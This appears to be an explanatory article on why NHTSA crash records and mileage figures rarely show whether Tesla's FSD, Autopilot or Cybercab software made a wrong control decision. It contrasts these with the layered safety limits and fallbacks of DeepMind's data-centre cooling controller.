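Journalists have found reports in NHTSA's files of fatal crashes that happened while Tesla's driver assistance was on. In one, a car crossed a highway median (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). In another, the car failed to stop at a junction (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged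 in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds more cases from the federal filings.

These reports establish little about the cause. They often don't specify whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. Parts of the federal records are also redacted, including the reasons the cars were stationary in the two cases with stationary cars. If the software stopped those cars, braking was the dangerous command, although engineers often treat it as the safe one. But there may have been a good reason to stop, or something other than the software may have stopped the cars.

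A count of crashes with driver assistance engaged can be misleading because it could include crashes in which the driver was accelerating, such as one in Texas in June 2026. A Tesla drove into a house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car had been using an automated driving feature, and NHTSA opened a special investigation, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents separately from NHTSA, later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. This overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

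In the visibility investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it, so the count can include crashes that FSD did not cause. A car at 25 m/s covers 375 m in that time. FSD might have steered towards danger and then switched off, or the driver might have taken over in good time and made a separate mistake.

#### Cars without a driver to take over

In September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. A passenger can't brake or steer if the software makes a mistake, so another part of the system has to provide the fallback. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit the agency opened the day service began. The audit examines how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, not how the car drives.

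A month later NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes. If the allegation is right, the robotaxis broke the speed limit without causing harm, and the cause could be a missed sign, an out-of-date map or a bad choice of speed.

In April 2026, NHTSA closed another case, on a feature that lets an owner move a parked Tesla remotely. Tesla had issued six software updates, the last of which added a separate neural network to detect objects. NHTSA said it closed the case because the incidents were few and of low severity. According to Electrek, the agency added that closing the case does not mean it found the feature free of safety defects.

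### Learned control with several fallbacks

Data-centre cooling leaves more room for safeguards. In 2018 Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Its networks predict how possible settings would affect energy use, and a program then chooses among the settings. One decision works like this:

1. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
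2. The networks predict the energy use for many combinations of settings.
3. The system discards combinations that break the operators' safety limits or about which it has low confidence, and picks the one that should use the least energy.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings against its own limits before it carries them out.
5. If there is a problem, conventional rules take over. Operators can also switch to them at any time.

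A wrong decision therefore has to pass two sets of limits before it affects the plant. A conventional controller is also ready to replace the network, whereas in the hybrids that Song and colleagues tested in simulation, the two controllers shared the work.

The checks are easier to write for a cooling plant than for a car. An operator can specify a range of water temperatures that is safe in almost any situation. Steering has no such range, because the same angle can follow a bend or take the car into oncoming traffic. A limiter for a car would have to detect the road and the other vehicles, and it could fail to do so for the same reasons as the controller. There are also minutes between decisions in the data centre, while the driver of a car that sets off at a red light has two or three seconds to intervene.

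Google's announcement describes the safeguards that can limit the effect of a wrong decision, but it does not report how often they were needed, so it is not evidence of how often the controller makes wrong decisions.

### Why records rarely identify the wrong decision

When a car runs a red light, the crash report may state the speed, the place and whether FSD was on. To attribute the error to the control decision, an investigator also has to know whether the software classified the light as red or green. An end-to-end network may not produce such a classification, and the signal shown on the car's display may not be what determined the command.

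NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) shows how much information an investigator needs. For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes:

- the traffic lights, signs and lane markings that the software detected, and whether it was right about them
- any conflict between what it detected and its map
- the movement it planned
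- the alerts it gave, and whether it judged the driver to be attentive
- the driver's own steering, braking and acceleration

NHTSA also asked whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash. With all of this information, an investigator could often tell whether a crash involved a misread light, a bad map or a driver who reacted late, but the published records contain only parts of it. Even a complete timeline wouldn't show what kind of fault caused a wrong decision, or prove that a different command would have avoided the crash.

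### Why crash counts aren't failure rates

We can't judge how well FSD handles poor visibility from nine crashes without knowing how many miles it drove in those conditions. As an invented example, if cars drove a billion miles with FSD during the period, nine such crashes would be one per 111 million miles. But if only 1% of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, the rate in those conditions would be one per 1.1 million miles.

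In both investigations, NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD on. In the July 2026 letter, the agency also asked for the mileage with Autopilot on and with a human driving. These totals would give an overall rate, but not the rate in fog or at red lights, because they aren't broken down by road conditions.

The number of incidents is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labels had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks some may have gone unreported. For the traffic investigation, Tesla searched its records for words people might use to describe a violation. The search returned many unrelated records, and in January 2026 Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to its request for more time, published by NHTSA (2026). One event can also appear in several records, such as a complaint and a crash report.

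Comparisons with human drivers have the same weaknesses. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA, citing a Reuters investigation of Tesla's claim that FSD is far safer than human driving. The office called the analysis behind the claim weak and misleading, and criticised gaps in the data that NHTSA collects. A fair comparison would need similar roads, weather and cars for human and automated driving. It would also have to account for the supervising driver, since a crash that the driver prevents counts in FSD's favour.

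A crash rate per mile, even if measured perfectly, would not show how often a controller makes wrong decisions. A controller that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour of driving. Most leave no public record, including wrong decisions that the controller corrected a moment later, that the driver caught, or that happened on an empty road.
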